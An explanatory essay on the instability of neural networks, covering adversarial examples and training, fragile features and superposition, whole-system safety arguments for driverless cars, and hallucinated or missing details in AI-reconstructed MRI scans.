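The two-pixel scanner from the previous section shows how jittering works. Its measurement is 0 for the blank image and 0.01 for the image with a bright second pixel. Suppose half of the training patients have the bright pixel. A network that minimises the average squared error learns to output, for each measurement, the average of the images that could have produced it, weighted by their probability. With noise of typical size 0.001, a measurement of 0.01 almost certainly comes from a bright pixel, so the network outputs one. Its output has to switch quickly between the two measurements, so it amplifies small changes up to 2,500 times. With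 noise of typical size 0.1, the measurement gives almost no information about the pixel, so the network outputs a half-bright pixel for every patient, and the output never changes by more than a quarter as much as the input.

Jittering makes a network stable by training it to ignore distinctions finer than the added noise. If the scanner is that noisy, the network loses nothing, because nobody could have made those distinctions from the measurements. The network loses real information if the developer adds much more noise than the scanner produces.

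A theorem in *Deep neural networks can stably solve high-dimensional, noisy, non-linear inverse problems* (Lerma Pineda and Petersen, 2022) also supports this view. It applies to measurements that consist of D numbers but vary in only d independent ways. Under some technical conditions, an accurate network exists for which small random noise causes a squared change in the output of at most a constant times d/D times the squared size of the noise. This is because random noise spreads over all D directions, and only the part along the d meaningful directions changes the output much. With d = 100 and D = 10,000, the typical change in the output is a tenth of the size of the noise, times a constant. The paper also shows that training on randomly perturbed examples can find a network with the same stability.

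That constant depends on how sharply the correct image varies with the measurements, and it would be large for the two-pixel scanner. The theorem also covers random noise, not worst-case noise. Lerma Pineda and Petersen accept that reconstruction often seems unable to be both very accurate and stable, and claim only that networks can be robust when the noise is substantial. Their result is therefore compatible with the kernel argument.

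### Why a stable image does not give a stable diagnosis

Genzel and colleagues also fed images from several of their reconstruction methods to a digit classifier and searched for perturbations of the measurements that would change its label. Accuracy was almost perfect for small perturbations but dropped to zero as they grew, whether the reconstruction came from a network or from total variation. The images were still good, and the 9 in their example was still easy to read. A hospital with stable reconstruction software could therefore still get wrong results from an unstable program that reads the scans.

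Jittering does not cure this, as Goodfellow and colleagues had already found with digits. The usual remedy for classifiers is adversarial training, which uses the worst perturbation a search can find in place of random noise. In symbols, the developer looks for the weights θ that achieve

min over θ of the average over examples (x, y) of [ max over |δ| ≤ ε of loss(θ; x + δ, y) ],

where x is an image, y its correct label, δ a perturbation, and the loss a number that measures how wrong the classifier is. In practice, training repeats these steps:

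1. Take a small batch of labelled images.
2. Keep the weights fixed and search, for each image, for the perturbation within radius ε that increases the loss most.
3. Adjust the weights to reduce the loss on the altered images, keeping the original labels.
4. Move on to the next batch and search afresh, since the changed weights have different weak points.

If the search takes ten gradient steps, each adjustment of the weights needs about eleven times as much computing as in ordinary training.

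Adversarial training also changes which patterns a classifier relies on. Suppose a classifier has to tell A from B using 10,000 weak inputs and one strong one. Each weak input averages +0.005 for A and −0.005 for B, with random variation of about 0.1, so it is of little use on its own. But the sum of the weak inputs averages +50 for A and −50 for B and varies by about 10, so its sign gives the wrong answer about once in 3.5 million cases. The strong input averages +0.5 for A and −0.5 for B and varies by 0.4, so its sign gives the right answer 89% of the time. Ordinary training will therefore favour the weak inputs.

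If a perturbation changes every input by 0.01, the sum of the weak inputs moves by 100, from +50 to −50, and the classifier is almost always wrong. The strong input moves from 0.5 to 0.49, which hardly matters. Adversarial training would make the classifier drop the weak inputs, and its accuracy on unaltered examples would fall from nearly 100% to 89%.

### Useful but fragile patterns

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019), Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues argue that real image collections resemble this example. They call a feature useful if it correlates with the correct label, and robustly useful if it still does so after the worst perturbation of a given size. They claim that photographs contain many features that are useful but not robust, which people can't see and which ordinary training doesn't penalize models for using.

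To test this, they took each CIFAR-10 picture, chose a wrong label for it, and altered the picture imperceptibly so that an ordinary classifier would give that label. They stored the altered pictures under the wrong labels, so a person looking at the new collection would see dogs marked "cat" and ships marked "frog". They then trained a new classifier on it from scratch and tested it on normal pictures with correct labels.

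The new classifier got 63.3% right when the researchers chose the wrong labels at random, where guessing would give 10%. In a second version, they always replaced a given label with the same wrong one, so that a classifier relying on the visible content would be wrong about every normal picture. The new classifier still got 43.7% right. It could only have learned this from the tiny perturbations, so they must contain real information about what cats and frogs look like. This also explains why perturbations transfer between networks, since networks trained on similar pictures pick up similar fragile features.

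The result has been reproduced, but it doesn't apply to every adversarial example. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues repeated the experiment in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) and got accuracies of 62.0% and 33.4%. They then built the same kind of training set from perturbations chosen to fool one network but not others trained in the same way. Classifiers trained on it got only 11.3% and 7.8% right, about the same as guessing. These perturbations exploit quirks of a single network and contain almost no useful information. Flipping, cropping or slightly rotating a picture altered this way restored its original label about 86% of the time, whereas 95% of ordinary adversarial examples kept their wrong label.

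If fragile features in the data were the only cause of instability, developers could filter them out and then train as usual. Ilyas and colleagues used an adversarially trained network to do this filtering, and ordinary training on the filtered pictures gave some robustness. Crawford and colleagues' figures for CIFAR-10, given as percentages of test pictures classified correctly, show how much.

| Training | Unaltered | 3/255 | 8/255 | 16/255 |
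|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.1 | 3.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Ordinary, on filtered pictures | 84.5 | 42.2 | 2.0 | 1.7 |
| Adversarial | 87.8 | 83.2 | 61.6 | 14.2 |

Filtering the training data helps against perturbations of 3/255 but is almost useless at 8/255. Crawford and colleagues report that *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) took this gap as a sign that robust features alone are not enough for a robust network. Crawford and colleagues themselves explain the gap by arguing that robust features are partly built out of fragile ones, which ordinary training picks up again. Under either explanation, filtering the data does not remove the need to change the training objective.

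### Too many features in too little space

A newer explanation looks at how networks store features. A layer with 20 numbers can keep 20 features completely separate by giving each a direction at right angles to all the others. It can store 100 if the directions overlap slightly, an arrangement known as superposition. The price is interference. If feature i has strength aᵢ and direction vᵢ (of length 1), then reading out feature j gives

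aⱼ + the sum over all other features i of aᵢ(vᵢ · vⱼ).

In a normal picture few features are present at once, so the sum stays small, but a perturbation can slightly activate many features. If 100 features each overlap with "wheels" by 0.1, and a perturbation gives each a strength of 0.1, the readout for "wheels" rises by 100 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 1, as if wheels were fully present.

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested the idea on toy networks that pack 100 features into 20 numbers. Networks that packed in more features were generally more vulnerable, and adversarial training reduced the packing. For a real image classifier, they could show only the second effect, and only indirectly, by finding that the activity inside robust versions was easier to break down into separate features.

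In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025) tested networks on an artificial task. When the network had enough room to keep all classes separate, 1,000 attempts to find a damaging perturbation failed at every size tested. When the network had less room, the search succeeded, and the perturbations closely matched those predicted from the overlaps.

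The evidence from real pictures is weaker. When Stevinson and colleagues forced the ten CIFAR-10 classes through a layer of only two numbers, the overlaps between classes predicted the pattern of successful perturbations with a correlation of 0.89. With ten numbers, the correlation was only 0.16. They conclude that superposition is enough to cause vulnerability but is not necessary for it. A common training setting that keeps weights small could bring the effect back without a narrow layer, raising the correlation from 0.14 to 0.79. This supports the view that training choices matter, though here a standard choice seems to make the problem worse.

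Gorton and Lewis point out that if superposition is the main cause of instability, training a network to be robust means giving up some of the capacity it gains by packing features together. A developer might make up for this with a larger network, but that would cost more.

### How far has adversarial training got?

In Crawford and colleagues' 2026 experiment on CIFAR-10, training for robustness raised robust accuracy at a perturbation size of 8/255 from 0.7% to 61.6%, but lowered ordinary accuracy by 6.3 percentage points. They searched only for changes that produced a particular wrong label, so a search that counted any wrong label might find more failures.

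The most robust model in Bunzel's 2026 survey reaches about 75% robust accuracy at the same radius. Its accuracy on unaltered pictures is within about two percentage points of the ordinarily trained networks in these papers, so the loss of ordinary accuracy has nearly disappeared on this benchmark. On ImageNet, the best of the four models that Reznik and colleagues listed in 2026 has lower robust accuracy than this model, even at half the radius.

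The effect of scale is less clear. Gorton and Lewis cite work in which extra unlabelled data reduced the trade-off between ordinary and robust accuracy, and their own account suggests that larger networks should help. But better ordinary accuracy has not brought robustness with it, as the 0.7% figure shows. Training has made a very large difference, but the problem remains unsolved after more than a decade of research.

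### Where better training falls short

Some defences looked successful only because the search for damaging perturbations was weak. Suppose a defence rounds every pixel to one of a few grey levels before the model classifies the picture. A tiny change to a pixel then usually has no effect, so the gradient is zero and a search that relies on it fails. A damaging perturbation may still exist, and someone may find it by searching on a copy of the model without the rounding. Ilyas and colleagues cite two papers on such failures. In 2017 Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner bypassed ten methods of detecting adversarial examples, and a year later they and Anish Athalye showed that defences that obscure the gradient give a false sense of security.

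The same doubt applies to reconstruction. Genzel and colleagues warn that their search may have missed the true worst case. Darestani and colleagues give the same warning about theirs, and for that reason decline to rank the methods' robustness. However, Genzel and colleagues' search did find the blow-up in the network trained without noise. This counts in the networks' favour because it shows that the search could detect severe instability.

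Robustness to one change also may not carry over to another. The adversarially trained network in Crawford and colleagues' table falls from 61.6% to 14.2% when the radius doubles. Darestani and colleagues cite a study of image classifiers in which training on larger and more varied datasets helped against natural changes in the data, but other methods meant to improve robustness did little. Hospitals and carmakers may therefore benefit more from collecting varied data than from adversarial training.

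Stability can also depend on how the scanner takes measurements. When Genzel and colleagues switched to the sampling pattern of a public MRI competition, which leaves out whole lines of measurements, worst-case perturbations produced line-shaped artefacts in images reconstructed by a network and by total variation. They explain that vertical details lie closer to the kernel under this pattern, which means that these details have less effect on the measurements. In such cases, changing the scan may be better than changing the training.

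The most serious objection in medicine is that jittering can wash out unfamiliar details. In the two-pixel example with strong noise, the network drew the pixel at half brightness because half of the training patients had it. If only one patient in 1,000 had it, the network would draw it at a thousandth of full brightness, and the finding would vanish. *Can stable and accurate neural networks be computed?* makes this objection to Genzel and colleagues, using the ellipse network from the previous section as its example. That network was stable, as they had said it would be, but it washed out an unfamiliar detail.

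Darestani and colleagues offer some evidence on the other side. On 22 knee images with real abnormalities, the most accurate network also recovered the small abnormal regions best, and the classical method did worst. But they had trained the networks on knee scans from the same collection, which probably contained similar injuries. Rare lesions are a harder test, and developers can add examples to the training set only of the kinds they already know about and can find scans for.

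## The view that only the failure rate of the whole system matters

Many people who build finished products think the whole system should be judged, whereas the mathematicians and the engineers who hope to train instability away judge a network on its own. A car that misreads one camera frame still has its radar, its map and the next frame, and a hospital can repeat a scan or ask a radiologist to check it. These developers accept that single networks are unstable but ask whether the whole system does more harm than human drivers and doctors would.

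### Knocking over the stop sign

Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) gave an early statement of this view in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*. The group, from Google Brain and Princeton, included Ian Goodfellow, who had helped make adversarial examples famous. They looked for a real product that someone would want to attack and could attack only with changes too small to see, but did not find a convincing one. For example, someone who streams a boxing match illegally can visibly crop the picture to get past a copyright filter, because the viewers don't mind.

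The usual example of an attack was a stop sign altered so that self-driving cars misread it. Gilmer and colleagues replied that an attacker could cover the sign with a bag or knock it down, which takes no knowledge of machine learning. Signs also blow over in the wind, and detectors miss some undamaged ones, so cars have to cope with undetected stop signs even if nobody attacks them.

They also doubted that cars would gain from a classifier that resists tiny perturbations but does worse on ordinary signs. As an invented example, suppose cars pass a million stop signs, ten of which someone has subtly altered. An ordinary network that misses 1 in 1,000 ordinary signs and all ten altered ones misses about 1,010 in total. A robust network that misses none of the altered signs but 3 in 1,000 ordinary ones misses about 3,000, so the unstable network is the better choice if only the total number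 of missed signs matters.

This is a good argument against treating invisible pixel changes as the main security threat to cars. It is a weaker argument against worrying about instability in general, because rain or dirt on a sign can cause errors without an attacker. The figure of 1 in 1,000 is accurate only if the test included enough rain and dirt. Gilmer and colleagues themselves called object detection "extremely brittle" and cited an experiment in which moving one object in the background sometimes made a detector miss others.

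### Moving cameras and many frames

A car also sees a sign many times as it approaches. Lu, Sibai and colleagues argued in *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection* (2017) that this weakens attacks, because a perturbation that works at one distance or angle tends to fail at others. They printed stop signs with and without perturbations and photographed them from two distances. At half a metre, a standard detector found 65% of the unperturbed signs but only 29% of those perturbed by the most damaging of three methods. At 1.5 metres, it found 28% of the unperturbed signs and 27% of the perturbed ones, so the perturbation had almost no effect. They then attached printed signs to a real stop sign and drove towards it with a camera on the windscreen. In one case, the detector mistook a perturbed sign for a sports ball in two frames and recognised it in the rest. They concluded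 that a majority vote over recent frames should keep the car safe.

The experiment supports the idea less firmly than the title suggests. At 1.5 metres, the detector missed most signs, altered or not. One perturbation aimed at a separate traffic-sign classifier worked better from further away. Lu and colleagues also left open whether a perturbation could work from most viewpoints. Five months later, three of them largely answered that question in *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors* (Lu, Sibai and Fabry, 2017). They made physical objects that fooled detectors, although the perturbations had to be large.

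Voting over frames works well against random errors. If a detector is wrong in 10% of frames, independently each time, a majority of 11 frames is wrong only about once in 3,400 cases. But if something about the sign causes the error, the frames tend to be wrong together and voting helps little. Lu and colleagues had noted in July that ordinary detector errors were "quite random while adversarial effects are quite consistent". *Weighted Average Precision* (2020) reports that tracking objects from frame to frame makes an attack harder but does not prevent a carefully designed one.

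### What developers rely on now

Developers now base their case on varied sensors, software checks and backup computing as well as repeated frames. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes driverless taxis that combine cameras, radar and lidar, which measures shapes with laser light. Cameras can read signs and traffic lights, while radar works through heavy rain and fog. The cars also use a detailed map, which may still show a stop sign that has fallen over. Separate software checks every path the main system proposes against physical limits and traffic laws, and acts as a "hard backstop" if the path is dangerous. According to Waymo's *A look under our trunk* (2026), the onboard computer is built like two independent engines, and if one develops a fault, the other takes over.

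A perturbation can crash such a car only if the resulting error is not corrected by comparison with other sensors, lasts long enough to affect the planned path and gets past the final check. Low robust accuracy on single images does not show how often that happens.

Engineers have a formal standard for comparing automated driving with human driving, called positive risk balance. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) describes it as requiring that switching the system on reduces risk on average. One way to check this is to compare incident rates with those of human drivers at each level of injury, so that a developer can't offset extra deaths with fewer minor injuries. Waymo's *Safe to Deploy* (2025) argues that no single metric can establish safety, and sets out twelve criteria for judging the "absence of unreasonable risk".

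The same reasoning applies in a clinic, where both the program and a radiologist may read the scan, and a suspicious finding usually leads to further tests before anyone operates. The fair comparison is between care with the program and care without it, which screening trials measure.

### Does waiting cost lives?

If an imperfect system is already safer than people, delaying its use to perfect its networks may lead to more deaths. In 2017, Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of RAND, an American research organisation, estimated how many deaths delaying automated cars could cause. Their report, *The Enemy of Good*, compares allowing the cars once they are 10% safer than the average human driver with waiting until they are 75% or 90% safer.

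The calculation needs many assumptions. In *RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)*, Kalra and Groves (2017) let the user choose how fast total driving grows, how much safer ordinary cars become, when automated cars arrive, how quickly they spread and how much extra travel they lead to. The user also sets how safe the automated cars are at first and later, and whether owners can upgrade old ones. The model doesn't predict any of these inputs, but uses them to calculate road deaths in each year with and without automated cars.

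RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) describes two of the 500 scenarios. In one, the cars arrive in 2020 when they are 10% safer, become about 90% safer by 2035 and account for 80% of miles after 40 years. They save 1.1 million American lives by 2070. In the other, regulators hold the cars back until 2040, when they are nearly perfect. The cars then take only 30 years to reach 80% of miles, but they save only 580,000 lives by 2070. Over the long term, waiting did not save more lives in any scenario.

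The initial 10% improvement contributes little to this result. Suppose human drivers would cause 37,000 deaths a year, roughly the American figure for 2016. If cars that are 10% safer drive a tenth of the miles, they save 370 lives a year. If cars that are 90% safer drive 80% of the miles, they save about 26,600. Most of the benefit comes from having the much safer cars in wide use sooner, so the argument depends on early release speeding that up.

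RAND found that waiting would do little harm if the cars could improve quickly without widespread use, but considered such improvement implausible. It looks less implausible now. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) reports more than a tenfold reduction in serious-injury crashes compared with human drivers, after well over 100 million driverless miles. That is a tiny fraction of the nearly 3 trillion miles Americans drive each year. However, Waymo says nothing can replace experience on real roads without a driver, which favours a gradual release over a long wait.

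Kalra also saw a risk in releasing cars too early, because a public backlash after one crash could halt the industry and lead to more deaths than a delay would. Kalra thought the right moment probably lay between the two policies. Kalra's spouse had co-founded the self-driving company Nuro, but RAND stated that neither he nor the companies he had worked for influenced the research.

### When safeguards fail together

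The developers' case relies on safeguards that rarely fail at the same time. Suppose a car has two channels for detecting obstacles, and each fails once in 10,000 encounters. If the failures are independent, both fail together once in

10,000 × 10,000 = 100 million encounters.

Now suppose that 5% of each channel's failures have a cause that disables both. Such common-cause failures happen with a probability of

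0.05 × 1/10,000 = 1/200,000.

The car now misses obstacles 500 times as often as the first calculation suggested. Independent failures that coincide add almost nothing to the total. If the 5% share stayed the same, making each channel ten times more reliable would reduce joint failures only tenfold instead of a hundredfold. A third channel would not help against a cause that disables all three.

Using different kinds of sensor protects against some causes of failure. Bright sunlight, for example, can blind a camera without affecting radar. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes other faults that this doesn't protect against. Software can freeze or delay the data before the car combines it, and a badly calibrated sensor can report objects in the wrong place while seeming to work normally. The network that combines the sensor data may also be unstable. If it is,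 the result is unstable even when all the sensors work, and the car then depends on the final check.

Engineers can test for shared failures instead of assuming there are none. *Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System* (2023) examines a design for driverless freight trains with two channels that have separate cameras, processors, power supplies and wiring. Bad weather can still affect both channels, but at least one is expected to detect and report a fault. The paper tests statistically whether the remaining recognition errors are independent. This test is important for two neural networks because Szegedy and colleagues found that perturbations made for one network can fool another trained on different images.

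In a clinic, some cases are harder than others for both people and programs. Suppose a radiologist and a program each miss 10% of tumours. If their misses were independent, 1% of tumours would escape both. But suppose a tenth of tumours are faint, and each reader misses 55% of the faint ones and 5% of the rest. Each still misses 10% overall, but about 3.3% of tumours now escape both.

An unstable reconstruction method is a worse problem because the radiologist and the program use the same image. If the method has removed a lesion, neither can find it. Repeating the scan helps if random noise caused the error, but if the lesion lies in the kernel, an identical scan will miss it again, and only a different kind of scan or test can reveal it.

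People may also rely too much on the system they are supposed to check. *Rethinking the Maturity of Artificial Intelligence in Safety-Critical Settings* (Cummings, 2021) describes fatal crashes in which driving software failed to detect something ahead and inattentive drivers did not step in. A human backup is a separate safeguard only to the extent that the person is paying attention.

### How many miles would show that a car is safe?

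Measuring the whole system directly would avoid guesses about how its parts fail. The difficulty is that serious failures are rare. If a system fails with probability p in each trial, the chance of no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. To rule out a given p with 95% confidence, that chance has to be 5% or less:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p.

By the rule of three, if a system has no failures in n trials, we can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about 3/n. A program that makes no serious errors on 300 scans could still make one in every 100 scans.

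Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, applied the same formula to cars in 2016. They took the American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles and treated each mile as a trial. That gives

n ≈ 3 / 0.0000000109 ≈ 275 million miles

without a single death. A test fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years. Less severe outcomes happen more often and therefore need far fewer miles.

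| Outcome | Human rate per 100 million miles | Failure-free miles needed |
|---|---|---|
| Death | 1.09 | 275 million |
| Reported injury | 77 | 3.9 million |
| Reported crash | 190 | 1.6 million |

These are minimum distances, because any failure during the test increases the number of miles needed. Kalra and Paddock calculated that a fleet with a death rate near that of human drivers would have to drive about 8.8 billion miles to estimate that rate to within 20%.

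By 2016, Google's test cars had driven about 1.3 million miles. Waymo's total of more than 200 million miles provides a lot of evidence about injury rates, but even without any deaths it would only show that the death rate was below about 1.5 per 100 million miles, a limit that is higher than the human average.

This is a problem for the other RAND study, which assumes that regulators can tell when cars have become 10% safer. By Kalra and Paddock's method, showing a 10% lower death rate would take about 22 billion miles, which a fleet could realistically drive only after a large-scale release. Ladkin (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a discussion among safety engineers, defended the 2016 calculation and pointed out that aerospace researchers had reached the same conclusion more than two decades before it.

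### One network in every car

The rule of three assumes that miles are independent trials of the same system. Critics of the whole-system view object that a fleet's miles are not independent and do not all test the same system.

When one human driver fails to notice a road worker in an unusual jacket, the next may well notice, but cars running the same network are likely to make the same mistake wherever that jacket appears. Millions of miles driven before anyone wore the jacket provide little evidence about how the cars will respond to it. If the fleet has met the jacket 30 times without an error, then by the rule of three, the failure rate in that situation could still be up to about 10%, however good the overall record is. A shared network also lets developers correct a mistake in every car with one update.

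But updates weaken the earlier evidence. Koopman (2025), in the same discussion, argued that any software update or change in the cars' surroundings may invalidate previous experience. Suppose a fleet drives 4 million miles a week and receives new software every six weeks. Each version then drives 24 million miles. Even with no deaths, that record would only put an upper bound of 12.5 per 100 million miles on the version's death rate, more than ten times the human rate. Discarding all earlier evidence after a minor change would be too strict, but a long record can also create false confidence. Cummings gives the example of the Boeing 737 MAX, whose makers treated new control software as part of an aircraft that had been in service for more than fifty years.

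Waymo's answer is to review each safety-relevant update against its twelve criteria before release. In slides on the company's approach, Victor (2021) says that staff from different departments review new software and a safety board gives final approval before it goes out to the fleet. Waymo can also use simulation to test an update on dangerous situations that its cars might not meet on the road for years.

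This is a reasonable answer, but it could have a common-cause problem of its own. Waymo develops the driving software, the simulator and the program that grades the driving from the same underlying model. If that model represents a hazard poorly, the simulator may leave it out and the grading program may fail to detect it. This makes evidence from real roads and independent tests more valuable, although the shared origin does not prove that all three miss the same hazards.

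### Is a lower average enough?

A precise failure rate still needs a baseline for comparison. Koopman warns that human crash rates vary widely with conditions, so companies can choose a baseline that makes their cars look safer. A company could compare its cars' record in easy conditions with a human average that includes dangerous ones. Kalra and Paddock's figure of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles includes motorcyclists, whose death rate per mile is about 20 times the overall rate. A baseline for cars alone would be a stricter standard.

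A lower average can also hide a transfer of risk from one group to another. Suppose automated cars reduce road deaths in a city from 100 to 60 a year, while pedestrian deaths rise from 10 to 20. The whole system is safer, but pedestrians face more risk without having agreed to it. Koopman includes such transfers and negligent driving among the reasons why net failure rates are not enough. *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk for Automated Vehicle Safety* therefore adds legal and ethical considerations to the engineering ones.

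Developers have not settled the matter either. *In the Driver's Seat* (2026), a study of testing at several companies, found that participants struggled to define when a driving system is "safe enough", and none reported a generally effective solution. One participant used structured safety arguments but still found it difficult to set an acceptable overall level of safety. That decision may require ethical and legal judgement as well as test results.

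## Do medical scans reconstructed by AI show false or missing details?

Scans reconstructed by AI sometimes show false details or miss real ones, both in laboratory tests and in hospitals. It is much less clear how often this happens with the products hospitals use, whether instability is the cause, and whether it changes patients' diagnoses. Most of the evidence comes from MRI, where AI reconstruction is already in routine use.

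### Why scanners leave measurements out

Patients have to lie still while an MRI scanner gradually collects its measurements. Shorter scans are easier on people who are in pain or claustrophobic, leave less time for movement to spoil the images, and let a hospital scan more patients. In CT, taking fewer measurements can also reduce the radiation dose.

A hospital can shorten an MRI scan by skipping some measurements, averaging fewer repeats or recording a coarser image. Each has a drawback. For example, averaging half as many repeats makes the image about 1.4 times as noisy, because random noise falls with the square root of the number of repeats. Engineers were already compensating before AI with parallel imaging, which combines the signals from several receiver coils around the body, and compressed sensing, which relies on images being sparse. A network can go further because it has learned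 from many earlier scans what bodies usually look like. But it follows from the earlier kernel argument that anything the measurements do not determine then comes from other patients' scans.

Commercial AI products typically make scans two to four times faster, according to Haller et al. (2025) in *The current status of AI accelerated MRI techniques in clinical use*. This multiple is called the acceleration factor.

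### Six networks and three tests

The best-known evidence of trouble is a set of experiments by Antun, Renna and colleagues (2020), in *On instabilities of deep learning in image reconstruction*. They chose six research networks that performed well and differed in design, training images and the share of measurements they used. They then tried three kinds of change:

- **Tiny worst-case changes.** A search looked for a small perturbation of the image that altered the reconstruction as much as possible.
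- **Small visible details.** The researchers added playing-card symbols or the words "CAN U SEE IT" to an image and checked whether the reconstruction still showed them. The symbols stood in for something like a small tumour.
- **More measurements.** They gave the network more measurements than it had used in training, which ought to improve the image.

| Network | Measurements used | Training images | Tiny changes | Visible details | More measurements |
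|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUTOMAP | MRI, 60% | Brains | Failed | Kept | Cannot accept them |
| DAGAN | MRI, 20% | Brains | – | Badly blurred | Worse image |
| Deep MRI | MRI, 33% | Hearts | Failed | Kept | Better image |
| MRI-VN | MRI, 15% | Knees | Failed | Partly lost | No improvement |
| Med 50 | CT, 50 lines | Medical CT scans | Failed moderately | – | Worse image |
| Ell 50 | CT, 50 lines | Ellipses | – | All lost | Much worse image |

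(A dash means that the main article describes no result.)

Deep MRI reproduced the symbols and letters clearly, although its training images contained nothing like them and the researchers had cut its measurements from 33% to 25%. But perturbations that were almost invisible in the original image produced obvious artefacts, which are features that don't correspond to anything in the body. The researchers tried three perturbations of increasing size. The largest distorted the reconstructed image so badly that a doctor would have rejected it. The smallest was completely invisible and produced an artefact that was hard to dismiss as unreal, which makes it more worrying in a clinic than the largest.

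AUTOMAP failed differently. The researchers drew a faint heart on a brain image and applied increasingly large perturbations. The heart gradually disappeared from the reconstruction, leaving what looked like ordinary noise. Radiologists often see noise in MRI, so they might have no reason to suspect that the software had removed something.

Networks that were very stable in one of these two tests tended to be very unstable in the other, which fits the trade-off between stability and fine detail described earlier. The Ell 50 result is the least surprising, since a network trained only on ellipses is unlikely to reproduce a card symbol.

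The test with extra measurements matters because some MRI machines let the operator change the share of measurements for every scan. If a network was trained for 25% and the operator switches to 35%, the image may get no better or even get worse. Antun and colleagues concluded that a hospital might need hundreds of networks to cover all its settings, and that each would need separate testing because their instabilities could be completely different.

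As a control, they ran classical methods that assume sparse images on the same altered data. The tiny perturbations did not affect these methods, so the scan still contained the information the networks had got wrong. However, the perturbations were tailored to the networks, and classical methods have their own worst cases, as Darestani and colleagues and Genzel and colleagues later found. The control therefore shows that these artefacts came from the networks, but not that classical methods are safe in general. This objection is weaker for the test with visible details, because nobody had chosen the card symbols to suit a particular network.

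### Why an artefact that survives noise can still be rare

Antun and colleagues tested whether an artefact would survive a small change to the worst-case perturbation that caused it. An artefact that disappeared after the slightest change would have little practical importance. They added random noise with a quarter of the perturbation's magnitude to the smallest Deep MRI perturbation, and the artefact remained.

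Some simple geometry explains why. Take a scan with 16,384 measurements, like the fast scan in the kernel argument. Random noise spreads over all 16,384 directions, so the part that lies along any one of them is typically 1/√16,384, or 1/128, of its length. Noise a quarter as long as the perturbation therefore strengthens or weakens it by only about

1/4 × 1/128 ≈ 0.2%.

The rest of the noise points in other directions, most of them probably harmless. The perturbation survives almost intact, and so does its artefact.

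But noise of the same overall size as the perturbation could produce the artefact by itself only if its component in the damaging direction were 128 times larger than usual. This will never happen in practice unless very many directions are damaging. So the bad perturbations fill a whole region, as the kernel argument predicts, but ordinary noise may never fall inside it.

The radiologists Haller et al. make this point when they call such tailored noise "vanishingly unlikely" in real life. For random noise, the arithmetic supports them. But Antun and colleagues pointed out that a real perturbation combines random noise with something more structured, such as a patient moving, unusual anatomy or a faulty part in the scanner. A fault could push the measurements in the same direction in every scan, and nobody can work out from geometry how often that direction is a damaging one. Antun and colleagues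 accepted that large statistical tests might show these artefacts to be infrequent, but thought such tests would take a vast effort.

### Lost details without a search for the worst case

The fastMRI challenge comes closer to ordinary use. The organisers take complete scans of real patients, remove most of the measurements and ask participants to reconstruct the images. Anyone can then compare a reconstruction with the complete scan to see whether it has added or lost something. *On Hallucinations in Inverse Problems* notes that even some of the highest-ranked entries in the 2020 round contained hallucinations. The networks made these errors on ordinary scans, without anyone searching for a damaging perturbation. *The scientific evidence of commercial AI products for MRI acceleration* (Fransen, Roest and colleagues, 2025) cites the results of that round as one of two sources for the danger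 that reconstruction adds false lesions or removes significant ones.

*On Hallucinations in Inverse Problems* also describes an experiment on fastMRI brain scans. The researchers took a detail from one patient's scan, kept only the part that hardly affects the measurements, and added it to another patient's scan. The details they used were blood vessels and a cyst recorded in the dataset's clinical annotations. The altered scans looked realistic, but a standard network working at eightfold acceleration produced images without the added details, so it would also have left out the cyst if the patient had really had it.

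The researchers also tried a mass from another scan, and it clearly affected the measurements. A method whose images fit its measurements could not have falsely shown that mass in a patient without it. So the risk depends on the lesion as well as the software.

The network gave nearly the same output for nearly the same input, so the missing cyst is not an example of instability. Eightfold acceleration is at least twice what most commercial products use. Haller et al. reproduce a series of brain images in which abnormalities fade as the acceleration factor rises, mostly above a factor of 24.

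### What happens with a product in hospitals

Deep Resolve Boost, a Siemens Healthineers product that US regulators have cleared for sale, is a good test case because several groups have studied it in patients. It alternates between fitting the image to the measurements and cleaning it up with a network, as Ruff, Staber and colleagues (2026) explain in *Quantification of edge-enhancing effects using accelerated deep learning reconstructed orbital MRI sequences*. MRI-VN, which failed the test with tiny changes, uses the same general approach. But Deep Resolve Boost was trained differently and works with different scan settings, so it would not necessarily fail too.

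The most worrying figures come from Hakim and colleagues, who compared the product with standard scans of the brain and nervous system in the *American Journal of Neuroradiology*. *On Hallucinations in Inverse Problems* quotes their main results:

- Image quality was good or fair in 94.5% of cases.
- Quality was better than or the same as in the standard scan for 95.7% of sequences. (A sequence is one of the several sets of images in an MRI examination, each showing tissue in a different way.)
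- New artefacts appeared in 84.8% of the accelerated sequences, often in the brainstem and the deep grey matter.
- Existing artefacts were more pronounced in 27.3%.
- Anatomical boundaries were less clear in some important regions, including the hippocampus and the cerebellum.

In two patients, the new artefacts were in the temporal lobes and could have been mistaken for disease. Other sequences from the same examinations, including detailed 3D images, showed that there were no lesions there.

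*On Hallucinations in Inverse Problems* overstates the evidence when it cites this study to show that hallucinations in MRI are not rare. The 84.8% figure covers artefacts of any kind, and many of these, such as stripes across the image, look nothing like anatomy or disease. The share of scans with a convincing false lesion is the more important figure, and it must be lower, perhaps much lower.

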